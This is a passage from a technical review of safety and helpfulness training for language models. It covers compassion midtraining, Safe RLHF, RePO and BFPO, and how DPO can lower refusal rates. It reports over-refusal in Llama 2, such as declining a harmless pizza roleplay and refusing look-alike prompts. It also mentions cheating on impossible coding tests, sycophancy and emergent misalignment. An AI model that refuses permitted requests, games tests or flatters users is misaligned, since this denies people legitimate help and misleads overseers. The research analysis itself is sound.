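*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) comes closer to testing values that the training data do not cover. Brazilek and Tidmarsh developed a way to teach a model compassion before its usual fine-tuning, by training it on synthetic documents, such as institutional reports, that presented concern for animals as a normal part of good decisions. The documents also linked this concern with being a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, so one might expect helpfulness training to reinforce it.

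Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, tested whether the compassion would last. They took a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on 3,000 such documents and trained it further on either helpfulness or coding data. For supervised fine-tuning, they used 5,000 examples from either Dolly, a set of general instructions and answers, or Magicoder, a coding dataset. They also ran reinforcement learning with 1,500 prompts, using different helpfulness data but the same coding dataset. For this they used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average.

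They measured compassion with ANIMA, a set of questions about situations involving animals. A language model judges whether each answer meets criteria such as acknowledging that animals can suffer and trying to minimize harm. The table shows the results on 30 English questions.

| Training after the compassion documents | ANIMA score | Share of the starting score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 100% |
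| Helpfulness, supervised fine-tuning | 35.7% | 59% |
| Coding, supervised fine-tuning | 65.2% | 108% |
| Helpfulness, reinforcement learning | 15.4% | 26% |
| Coding, reinforcement learning | 30.3% | 50% |

Supervised fine-tuning on helpfulness data lowered the model's compassion score by 24.6 points (95% interval 16.4 to 32.8). Fine-tuning on coding data raised the score slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. With reinforcement learning, both kinds of data reduced compassion, but helpfulness data reduced it more.

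In one question, a farmer asked about ways to manage several hundred wild horses, including culling. The model fine-tuned on Dolly recommended culling and fencing, gave a cost per animal and scored 0%. The model fine-tuned on code also listed culling first, but it mentioned fertility control, relocation and the ethical problems, and scored 100%. ANIMA scores are therefore higher when a model raises ethical concerns that the user did not mention. Learning to give shorter, more practical answers could lower a model's score without any deeper change in its values.

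The effect also appeared in other languages, although all the fine-tuning examples were in English. The score on non-English questions fell from 38.6% to 22.9% after fine-tuning on helpfulness and rose to 48.6% after fine-tuning on coding. This makes it less likely that the model had only picked up a few English phrases.

Several other problems make it hard to blame helpfulness itself:

- **Dolly is a weak dataset.** It contains errors and poorly written answers. On ANIMA's control questions, the model's score fell from 56% to 22% after training on Dolly, and 2 of 20 sampled answers contained garbled text. Seawell and colleagues accept that the model may have become worse in general.
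- **The reward models differed.** In reinforcement learning, the researchers used one reward model for helpfulness and another for coding, so the difference in compassion could come from either the prompts or the rewards.
- **There was no third subject.** Without training on, say, mathematics or random web text, the experiment cannot show whether helpfulness data is unusually damaging or coding data unusually harmless.

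The supervised runs also used no preference comparisons. The reinforcement learning run on helpfulness data is closer to RLHF, because its reward model had learned from human preferences, but that run had the mismatched rewards. All the models had trained on the compassion documents, so the percentages in the last column do not show how much of the *added* compassion survived. Measuring that would require the score of the same Llama model without the documents.

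Seawell and colleagues also report a more general loss of moral reasoning. On 67 English questions about morally uncertain situations, the helpfulness model scored 46.4% and the coding model 71.9%. But in another run with 67 questions in each of three languages, the gap on the English questions was only 2.8 points and not significant, so the evidence for a general loss is much weaker than the evidence about animals.

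Brazilek and Tidmarsh had already found that models trained on their documents were initially more compassionate than models trained on questions and compassionate answers (77% against 40% on ANIMA). That advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. Compassion learned this way seems easy to lose, though values learned from far more data may not be.

Preference training may have little effect on some values. *Value Drifts* (2025) measured stances on abortion and other contested topics in models that went through supervised fine-tuning and then trained on UltraFeedback or Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. PPO, DPO and a related method barely moved the stances from where supervised fine-tuning had left them. This fits the results of Li and colleagues, whose small models changed most during imitation on several tests. However, a stance on abortion differs from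 a habit of mentioning animal welfare, and Anthropic's data includes harmlessness comparisons.

### Features of a helpful assistant

One explanation for these wider changes is that a model learns many personas from its pretraining text, and later training strengthens whichever one fits the new data. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) suggests asking what sort of person would excel at the training task, and how that person would behave elsewhere. On this view, helpfulness training could have good or bad side effects, depending on whether it strengthens the persona of a conscientious adviser or of someone who is helpful only in the narrow sense of assisting with anything.

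OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) gives some evidence that helpfulness can support good behaviour. The study used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activations into features, many of which people can interpret. It compared GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. Among the 1,000 that weakened most, many of those that best restored good behaviour were related to answering questions and giving advice.

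The feature that weakened most was especially active where the assistant's answer begins. Artificially strengthening it brought the misalignment score below 1% in all the misaligned models without making them incoherent. Weakening such features in the original GPT-4o had a more limited effect. These features therefore seem to protect against misalignment, but losing them does not fully explain it.

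This is evidence against the idea that a helpful manner itself causes misalignment. But GPT-4o had learned to be helpful and safe together, so its "assistant" feature may represent both. The study did not test whether training on helpfulness alone would strengthen the feature, or whether the feature would then have the same protective effect.

### Rewarding honesty and other good traits

Good behaviour can also spread beyond the subjects covered in training. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with conversations designed to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The conversations covered 12 fields, including health, law and engineering, and each came with criteria for a good answer.

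The researchers compared this model with one trained with the same amount of computing power on ordinary data alone. The new model did better on 44 of 53 outside tests, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. In one example, a user who was about to stop taking a benzodiazepine asked only for calming films. The ordinary model recommended some, while the new one first warned that stopping suddenly could cause seizures.

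A model trained only on health conversations also improved in other fields. It did better on 17 of 19 tests, including tests of deception. On a test of whether models cheat when a coding task is impossible, its score rose from 0.14 to 0.40 (higher is better).

Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations as the first, but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead of the 15 traits. On ten representative tests of safety and health, this model did not differ significantly from the ordinary model, whereas rewarding the traits produced significant gains on seven. Rewarding helpfulness did not teach the wider good behaviour, but there was no clear sign that it removed any.

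Rewarding the traits also made the model more cautious. It refused 2.7% of requests in everyday conversations, up from 1.5%, and 23.9% of prompts in the alignment tests, up from 13.2%. Refusals don't explain all the gains, because the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when compared only on the prompts both models answered.

The new model was also more resistant to later harmful training. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. This result does not show that the traits were responsible, because ordinary reinforcement learning might offer similar protection.

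The comparison with the helpfulness reward is also limited, because that reward applied to only 5% of the data and the rest of the training was the same as the ordinary model's. A little extra helpfulness training evidently did little harm in that setting, but the experiment does not show what would happen if the model learned to pursue only helpfulness.

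## Llama 2 and Safe RLHF: separate scores for help and harm

To make a language model both helpful and safe, developers can train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then use both scores during reinforcement learning. Meta combined the two scores with a fixed rule when it trained the Llama 2 chat models. Safe RLHF instead maximizes helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. Both approaches made models safer. However, a limit on average harm can still allow many harmful answers, which later methods try to prevent.

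### Why Meta trained two reward models

Meta's paper on the models, *Llama 2* (2023), describes more than 1.4 million comparisons that annotators made for either helpfulness or safety. Separating the two tasks let Meta give specific instructions for each. It also made reward modeling easier, because a single model would have to distinguish dangerous prompts from safe ones as well as pick the better answer.

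The helpfulness and safety scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1, can differ widely for the same response. An answer explaining how people set up a Ponzi scheme scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. A refusal to help someone sell cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

Meta trained the helpfulness reward model partly on safety comparisons, and about 10% of the safety reward model's data concerned helpfulness. On Meta's safety test, the helpfulness model chose the safer response in 62.8% of pairs, almost as often as the safety model (64.5%). Anthropic's helpful-only reward models had scored far below chance on harmlessness. The overlap in training data probably explains part of the difference. The choice of pairs may explain more, since only 18% of Meta's safety comparisons paired a safe response with an unsafe one. In the rest, both responses were safe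 or both were unsafe.

### The rule that decides which score counts

Meta tagged the prompts that might elicit unsafe responses. During reinforcement learning, the reward for a response was

$$R_c=\begin{cases}R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged or } R_s<0.15\\ R_h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score. Meta then rescaled this reward and subtracted a KL penalty.

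In a weighted sum, a high enough helpfulness score can outweigh any amount of harm. Meta's rule prevents this when the prompt is tagged or the safety score is below 0.15. But the threshold alone misses many harmful responses. On Meta's safety test, 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of all the unsafe ones. The Ponzi answer's safety score of 0.21 is above the threshold, so its reward would be 0.21 if the prompt were tagged and 0.98 if it were not. The protection therefore depends heavily on tagging the right prompts.

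The rule could also encourage over-refusal. If Meta tagged a harmless prompt, the helpfulness score would not count, and a cautious refusal could earn a high reward.

### What more safety data changed

Meta's researchers also varied the amount of safety data. They kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. They trained all six versions from the pretrained model, so the experiment shows what safety data can teach, not whether helpfulness data removes refusals. (The paper describes this as an experiment on the RLHF stage but refers to its recipe for supervised fine-tuning, so the exact method is unclear.)

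With more safety data, the average safety score rose sharply and the least safe responses gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same, perhaps because the models already had plenty of helpfulness data. Both scores came from Meta's own reward models, and the researchers did not report how often each version complied with harmful requests.

Over-refusal increased with more safety data, mostly on unusual prompts. On the ordinary helpfulness test, the number of wrongly refused prompts rose from one to eight, or about 0.05%. On 210 harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe, the refusal rate rose from 15% to 27%. More safety data made the models safer without lowering average helpfulness, but it also made them refuse more safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Since the refusal rate was already 15% with the least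 safety data, some of the over-refusal probably came from other data.

In one prompt, the user asked the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invited her out for a slice. When trained without safety data, the model played along and scored 0.84 for helpfulness. When trained with all the safety data, it declined the invitation, objected to calling pineapple on pizza "an abomination" and scored 0.04. An average helpfulness score over ordinary prompts can easily hide such failures.

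### Separate labels and a cost model

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harm for the same responses. Crowdworkers first marked each response as safe or harmful. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. The workers then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer should rank higher for helpfulness and a refusal higher for harmlessness.

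Judging helpfulness and safety separately made the task clearer. Workers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. Dai and colleagues released the data, and later methods that combine both labels in a single loss use it.

They trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety marks. A higher cost means a more harmful response. For each pair, the cost model minimizes

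$$-\log\sigma(c_w-c_l)-\log\sigma(s_wc_w)-\log\sigma(s_lc_l)$$

Here $c_w$ is the cost of the more harmful response and $c_l$ is the cost of the less harmful one. The labels $s_w$ and $s_l$ are +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual comparison loss. The other two push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of safe responses below zero. For example, the term for a harmful response adds 0.13 to the loss if its cost is 2 and 2.13 if its cost is −2.

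The safety labels make a cost of zero the boundary between safe and harmful responses, so a developer can set a meaningful limit on cost. Comparisons alone don't provide this boundary.

### A limit on average cost

Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this is hard to achieve with neural networks, because the limit would apply to every possible response. Dai and colleagues therefore limited the average cost instead:

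$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le b$$

The helpfulness reward is $r$, the cost is $c$ and the limit is $b$. To enforce the limit, they train the model on the reward minus λ times the cost, and adjust the multiplier λ as training proceeds:

$$\ln\lambda_{\text{new}}=\ln\lambda+\alpha\lambda(\bar c-b)$$

Here $\bar c$ is a running average of recent costs and $\alpha$ scales each adjustment to $\lambda$. When the average cost is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises, giving harm more weight relative to helpfulness, and it falls when the average is below the limit. With $\lambda=1$ and $\alpha=0.04$, an average cost 2 points above the limit raises $\lambda$ to 1.08, and an average 2 points below the limit lowers it to 0.92.

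Suppose that complying with a request has a help score of 2 and a harm score of 1, while refusing has a help score of 0 and a harm score of −1. Subtracting λ times the harm score from the help score gives $2-\lambda$ for complying and $\lambda$ for refusing. Complying therefore scores higher when λ is below 1, and refusing does when λ is above 1. Suppose also that the limit on the average harm score is zero. If the model always complies, the average is 1, so λ rises until refusing scores higher. If the model always refuses, the average is −1, so λ falls until complying scores higher.

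### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's first Llama model fine-tuned to follow instructions. In each of three rounds, they collected new responses and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and ran reinforcement learning with $\tau=0.1$. From the second round, they added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful responses. They also tightened the limit on average cost from 0 in the first round to −3 in the next two.

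The share of harmful responses on the Safe RLHF paper's evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges rated the final model 364 Elo points above Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness, which correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

Both gains are large, but the constraint was not the only cause, because each round also added new data. The starting model was weak, so it had room to improve in both helpfulness and safety. It also gave harmful responses to about half the prompts, so the experiment shows that Safe RLHF can teach safe behaviour but does not show that it protects safe behaviour a model already has. Dai and colleagues did not report a refusal rate on safe prompts, so some of the safety gain could have come with over-refusal.

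A separate comparison supports using two labels. When the researchers relabelled the first-round responses with a single overall preference and trained with PPO, helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

### Does λ need to change during training?

Dai and colleagues also trained models with a fixed weight on cost, using seven values from 0.01 to 100. GPT-4 compared these models with Alpaca. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness too strongly, and weights of 5 or more did the same for harmlessness. Weights of 1 and 2 were better balanced, but still gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF.

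A fixed weight could still work as well, because in theory the exact solution to the constrained problem is also the solution for one particular fixed λ. Suppose the model in the example starts out complying 90% of the time, with $\tau=0.1$ and a limit of zero. The right λ is then about 1.11, which makes the optimal model comply half the time. With a fixed weight of 1, it would still comply 90% of the time, while with a weight of 2 it would refuse almost always. Testing only widely spaced weights could therefore miss the best one.

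Safe RLHF searches for the weight automatically, so a developer only has to choose the limit. Researchers still debate fixed weights, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty.

### How harmful answers can satisfy the limit

In the example, a model that complies half the time and refuses half the time has an average cost of zero, so it meets the limit even though half its answers are harmful. It also earns an average of 1 help point, while a model that always refuses earns none. Without a KL penalty, this even mix is the best solution to the constrained problem, so perfect optimization would not remove the harmful answers.

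Under a stricter limit of −0.8, the language model could comply only 10% of the time. But the result also depends on how the cost model scores refusals. If each refusal scored −3 instead of −1, the language model could comply 75% of the time under a limit of zero, because each refusal would offset three harmful answers.

Answers to safe prompts can also offset harmful answers in the average cost. Suppose 80% of prompts are ordinary requests whose answers each have a cost of −1, and the other 20% are dangerous requests. A model that complied with every dangerous request, at a cost of 1 each, would have an average cost of −0.6, well within the limit. The constraint allows this outcome, though Safe RLHF's 2.45% rate of harmful responses shows that training need not lead to it.

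### Penalizing each harmful answer

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation". They showed it with a model that already met the limit on average cost but still gave unsafe answers to nearly half the prompts. Further training with an average constraint did not make it safer.

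Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost with $\max(c,0)$, so a harmful answer keeps its full cost and a safe answer counts as zero, however low its original cost. Refusals therefore no longer offset harmful answers, and the even mix in the example now has an average cost of 0.5. Complying still scores $2-\lambda$, but refusing now scores 0, so the preferred answer switches from complying to refusing at $\lambda=2$. The penalty λ never falls, and it rises up to a cap as long as the model gives any harmful answers.

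Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two starting models. In the table, "change in helpfulness" means the change in average reward from the starting model.

| Starting model | Training | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe answers, cost model | Safe answers, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
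| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Supervised fine-tuning only | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

In the Safe RLHF results, safe answers offset harmful ones in the average. The Llama model's average cost was far below zero, yet the same cost model classified 23% of its answers as harmful. RePO made both models safer without lowering their average helpfulness, so it seems to have reduced the tradeoff between safety and helpfulness in this experiment.

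The cost model's percentages are probably too favourable, because the researchers used that model for both training and testing. GPT-4, which judged a partly different set of prompts, rated more than a quarter of RePO's answers unsafe, even though RePO penalizes every harmful answer.

RePO might also reduce over-refusal, because it does not reward a model for making an already safe answer more cautious. Peng and colleagues did not test this on safe prompts that look dangerous.

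### Adding a statistical guarantee

An average cost measured on a sample of answers can be below the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this in two steps. During training, they add a safety margin that grows with the variation in costs. Afterwards, they test the model on prompts they had set aside, and accept it only if an upper bound on its average cost is within the limit. For $m$ answers with average cost $\bar c$ and standard deviation $s$, the bound is

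$$U=\bar c+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

where $t$ depends on the required confidence and is about 1.28 for 90%. Suppose that the average cost is −0.1, the standard deviation is 2 and the limit is zero. With 1,000 answers, the bound is −0.02 and the model passes. With 500, the bound is 0.01 and it fails. If the model fails, the method returns no model at all, and a developer could go back to the starting model.

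In 30 trials at 90% confidence, the method never returned a model that broke the limit. This is consistent with the guarantee, although 30 trials cannot rule out a true failure rate of almost 10%. GPT-4 compared the method with Safe RLHF on Llama 3.2 3B, using 100 prompts. The new method won 55% of the comparisons on helpfulness and lost 30%. On harmlessness, it won 46% and lost 29%.

However, the guarantee still covers only the average. The model in the earlier example gives harmful answers 47% of the time, but its average cost is −0.06. With 1,000 test answers, the upper bound on that average is about −0.02, so the model would pass.

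The guarantee also requires deployment prompts to resemble those in the test, and it depends on the cost model. Chittepu and colleagues left out the two loss terms that Dai and colleagues used to separate safe from harmful responses at zero, so a cost below zero does not necessarily mean that a response is safe.

### Looking at the whole range of costs

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare all the costs of the trained model's answers with those of a reference model, usually the starting model. This is like sorting each model's answers by cost and comparing the two lists position by position. The aim is that the trained model's cost is no higher at any position, including among the worst answers. A developer can give the worst answers extra weight, for instance in a medical assistant.

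Chittepu and colleagues' training constraint is weaker than this aim. It adds up the improvements at each position and requires a minimum total, but does not subtract any deterioration. Suppose each list has ten answers, and the cost falls by 1 point at nine positions but rises by 3 at the worst. The measured improvement is still 0.9 points per answer. The researchers acknowledge that a high total does not by itself prove that the trained model is safer at every position. Giving the worst answers extra weight makes improvements there count for more, but the measure still leaves out deterioration.

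Their models were nevertheless less harmful than Safe RLHF's on test prompts from BeaverTails, and more robust on HarmBench, a separate benchmark of harmful requests. They also remained competitive on helpfulness. The method seems to improve safety in practice, even though its constraint does not rule out a few very harmful answers.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another method, which balances reward against cost while the model generates its answer, without changing the model's weights. The average constraint remains common, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still treats it as the standard objective for constrained RLHF.

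### Honesty, sycophancy and calibration

Meta tested the truthfulness of Llama 2's base and final chat models on TruthfulQA. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 50.2% in the base model to 64.1% in the chat model at 70 billion parameters, and from 33.3% to 57.0% at 7 billion. But Meta did not report this test for the six versions with different amounts of safety data, so the gains cannot be credited to the safety data or to the two reward models.

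Dai and colleagues measured honesty only indirectly. Accuracy was one of nine factors that GPT-4 considered when judging helpfulness, and one of the 14 harm categories covered misinformation about ethics, laws and safety. Peng and colleagues, and both studies led by Chittepu, evaluated only helpfulness and harm. None of these papers reports testing for sycophancy or testing whether the model's confidence in its answers matched its accuracy.

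A separate harm score would not necessarily improve any of these behaviours. Suppose a user states a mistaken but harmless belief about history. Agreeing with the user and correcting the mistake would both normally count as safe, so the helpfulness score would decide the reward under both Meta's rule and RePO. If that score favours agreement, training will still make the model more sycophantic.

Developers could also penalize agreement with false beliefs, using a separate score with its own limit and multiplier. This would resemble the agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues proposed. Dai and colleagues planned to extend their method beyond helpfulness and harm, but tested only those two objectives.

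## Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization and other single-loss methods

Safe RLHF requires a reward model, a cost model and reinforcement learning. Some later methods train directly on pairs of answers, as DPO does, and build safety into the loss. In Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization (BFPO), Zhang and colleagues give each pair a target that depends on which answer is more helpful and whether each answer is safe. BFPO made a model much less harmful while keeping it helpful, although a simpler loss achieved most of that gain on the same data.

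### How BFPO combines helpfulness and safety

Let $y_1$ be the more helpful answer in a pair and $y_2$ the less helpful one. BFPO minimizes

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2|x)}-\frac{g}{\tau}\right)^2,\qquad g=1.5\,s_1-0.5\,s_2-\alpha$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a harmful one. The two logarithms measure how far training has shifted the model towards the more helpful answer. The loss is zero when that shift equals $g/\tau$. With $\tau=1$, a label $g$ of 1 asks the model to make the more helpful answer 2.7 times as likely relative to the other, and a label of −1 asks for the reverse.

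| Safe answers in the pair | Label with α = 0 | Label with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the more helpful one | 1.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.5 |
| Only the less helpful one | −0.5 | −1 |

With α = 0, the model should keep its original preference between two harmful answers. With α = 0.5, it should favour the less helpful one, which assists less with the harm.

The paper is inconsistent about the sign of α. The main text says α is useful when negative, but the formula subtracts it, so a negative value would favour the more helpful of two harmful answers. The appendix restricts α to values between 0 and 1, and the main experiments use 0.5. The formula is therefore right, and "negative" probably describes the shift, −α.

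The shift does more than settle pairs of harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues prove that their loss is equivalent to RLHF with a reward that multiplies safety by helpfulness. In the general form of their proof, the reward is

$$(p_{\text{safe}}+\bar s-2\alpha)\left(p_{\text{help}}+\tfrac12\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{safe}}$ is the chance that people consider the answer safe, $\bar s$ is the average of that chance over the model's answers, and $p_{\text{help}}$ is the chance that the answer is more helpful than another one from the model. If $\bar s=0.9$ and α = 0, a harmful answer with the highest possible helpfulness gets a reward of 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, while a safe answer with the lowest gets only 1.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. Raising α to 0.5 changes these rewards to −0.15 and 0.45, so the safe answer ranks higher. At this setting, any clearly safe answer ranks above any clearly harmful one, and extra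 helpfulness lowers the reward of a harmful answer.

The proof assumes that the pairs come from the model being trained. In practice, developers use public datasets of other models' answers, so the equivalence is only approximate.

### Comparing data mixtures on Zephyr's recipe

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, the base model of Zephyr, on a mixture of helpful dialogues and safety data. They then ran BFPO on 30,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and 30,000 from the dataset that Dai and colleagues released with Safe RLHF. For comparison, they trained models on safety data alone and on a plain mixture of both kinds of data, where the preferred answer was the more helpful one in UltraFeedback and the safer one in the safety data.

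| Preference data and method | Helpfulness | Harmless responses | Harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, DPO (Zephyr) | 10.99% | 62.94% | 60.99% |
| Safety only, DPO | 4.34% | 96.91% | 76.66% |
| Plain mixture, DPO | 14.71% | 39.71% | 49.03% |
| Plain mixture, IPO | 13.15% | 89.76% | 74.09% |
| Both kinds, BFPO | 13.33% | 95.24% | 77.16% |

Helpfulness is a win rate on general instructions from AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length. The third column gives the share of responses to prompts designed to elicit harm that a classifier labeled harmless. The harmlessness score averages this share with results on tests of bias, ethics and toxicity. All five models scored between 56% and 60% on those tests, so the third column is much more informative than the average.

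Training on safety data alone produced a safe model that was far less helpful. DPO on the plain mixture produced the second most helpful model in all of these experiments, but also the most harmful. On AdvBench, a set of requests for harmful content, 4% of its responses were harmless, compared with 20% for Zephyr and 99% for the BFPO model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on a plain mixture tends to favour the helpfulness data.

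However, changing only the loss from DPO to IPO (identity preference optimization) raised the share of harmless responses from 40% to 90%. Like BFPO, IPO uses a squared loss with a finite target, but IPO's target is the same for every pair. The mixture was therefore not the main problem, and BFPO outperformed IPO by only 5.5 points.

Even that advantage may not come from the four-way label. BFPO also draws equal numbers of helpfulness and safety pairs for each update. With α = 0 and no balancing, its share of harmless responses was 88.76%, slightly below IPO's, and its helpfulness was 15.59%. Balancing then raised harmlessness by 4 points and lowered helpfulness by 3, so it mostly traded helpfulness for harmlessness.

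Raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 had a similar effect, increasing the share of harmless responses from 95.2% to 96.7% and reducing helpfulness from 13.3% to 7.2%. At lower values, the results were erratic. The harmless share was 92.9% at α = 0 but 87.4% at α = 0.1, which suggests that differences of a few points between single runs mean little.

The comparison with Zephyr is less controlled than the others. Zhang and colleagues used the publicly released model, which had no safety data in its supervised stage and was trained on about twice as many UltraFeedback pairs. They also did not publish results for their own model between the supervised stage and preference training, so it is unclear whether DPO on the plain mixture failed to teach safe behaviour or removed what the supervised stage had taught.

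### Training on an existing model's mistakes

A second experiment provides better evidence for the label. Zhang and colleagues gave Zephyr 9,000 harmful prompts, collected two responses to each and kept the roughly 1,500 prompts that produced harmful responses. Another model then ranked the responses to each prompt by helpfulness. Further training on this set with BFPO raised Zephyr's share of harmless responses from 63% to 89%, compared with 74% for DPO and 73% for IPO. BFPO also raised helpfulness from 11.0% to 14.4%.

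BFPO may have done better because many of these pairs probably contained two harmful responses. DPO and IPO have to treat one of the two as the winner, whichever rule picks it, and they set the same target for it as for a good response. BFPO instead makes the more helpful of the two less likely.

### Treating all of UltraFeedback as safe

BFPO needs a safety label for every answer, and UltraFeedback has none. Zhang and colleagues marked all its answers as safe, reasoning that helpfulness data usually goes through human filtering. This is a weak justification for UltraFeedback, since language models both wrote and scored its answers.

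If a harmful answer scores higher than the refusal it is paired with, the correct label would be −1. The assumption makes it 0.5, so BFPO trains the model to comply. Such pairs may be rare, but training on UltraFeedback's ShareGPT prompts alone made Tülu 2 less safe. A developer could reduce the problem by running a safety classifier on the answers first.

### How training on refusals can reduce refusals

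Adding safety pairs can backfire even when every label is correct, because DPO can make both answers in a pair less probable. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability, and study which answers become more probable instead.

In initial experiments with single-word answers, training the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" on one prompt lowered the probability of "No" from 85% to as little as 1%, averaged over ten runs. "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

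The cause is how a model represents words. It scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of an internal vector and that word's vector, and DPO shifts the internal vector in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose the preferred word is "No", with vector (1, 0), the rejected word is "Never", with vector (1, 1), and "Yes" has vector (−1, −0.5). The first number, which represents denial, is the same for "No" and "Never", so it cancels and leaves a shift of (0, −1). The score for "Never" falls by 1, the score for "No" does not change, and the score for "Yes" rises by 0.5. This makes "Yes" more likely relative to "No", even though "Yes" was not in the training pair.

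Whole answers behave similarly. Razin and colleagues measure how alike two answers are to the model with

$$H_w\cdot H_l-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the preferred and rejected answers. On UltraFeedback, pairs with higher scores caused larger falls in the probability of the preferred answer. A simple count of the differences in wording did not predict this.

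They then tested the effect on refusals in two safety-trained models. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt, and a refusal was always preferred to an answer that complied. For more than 70% of prompts, both answers were refusals, so a reward model chose the preferred one. After DPO, Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on new prompts fell by similar amounts.

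This training included no reward for helpfulness, so a fall in refusals after preference training does not prove that the labels favoured compliance. Some of the damage that helpfulness data appears to cause could come from likelihood displacement instead.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs whose answers were least similar, after adjusting for length, prevented the fall and raised refusal rates more than adding an imitation term to the DPO loss did. DPO on a separate set of human-labeled answers from a wide range of models also caused no displacement. Developers can therefore avoid the problem by training on pairs that contrast a clear refusal with clear compliance.

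BFPO might not avoid displacement. Its loss also depends only on the difference between two answers, and Razin and colleagues found displacement under IPO as well. BFPO counts a pair of refusals as two safe answers and keeps the pair with a label of 0.5.

### Perfect training scores and no refusals

DPO can also fail by changing the model's behavior too little. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) describe three attempts to make a small Brazilian Portuguese model refuse harmful requests. In one, they paired good refusals with the model's own harmful answers. After DPO, the model ranked almost every training pair correctly but refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The other two attempts used pairs from other sources and also failed, including one with about 28,400 pairs.

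In the attempt with near-perfect training scores, the preferred refusals had become more probable, so displacement was not the cause. DPO's training accuracy measures whether the refusal has become more likely relative to the harmful answer since training began, so it can be high even when the model would still choose the harmful answer. The final margin of 1.03 at $\tau=0.1$ means that the refusals' probability relative to the harmful answers had risen by a factor of about 30,000. A refusal that was originally a billion times less likely than the harmful answer would still be more than 30,000 times less likely. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem, severe overfitting in safety training with DPO.

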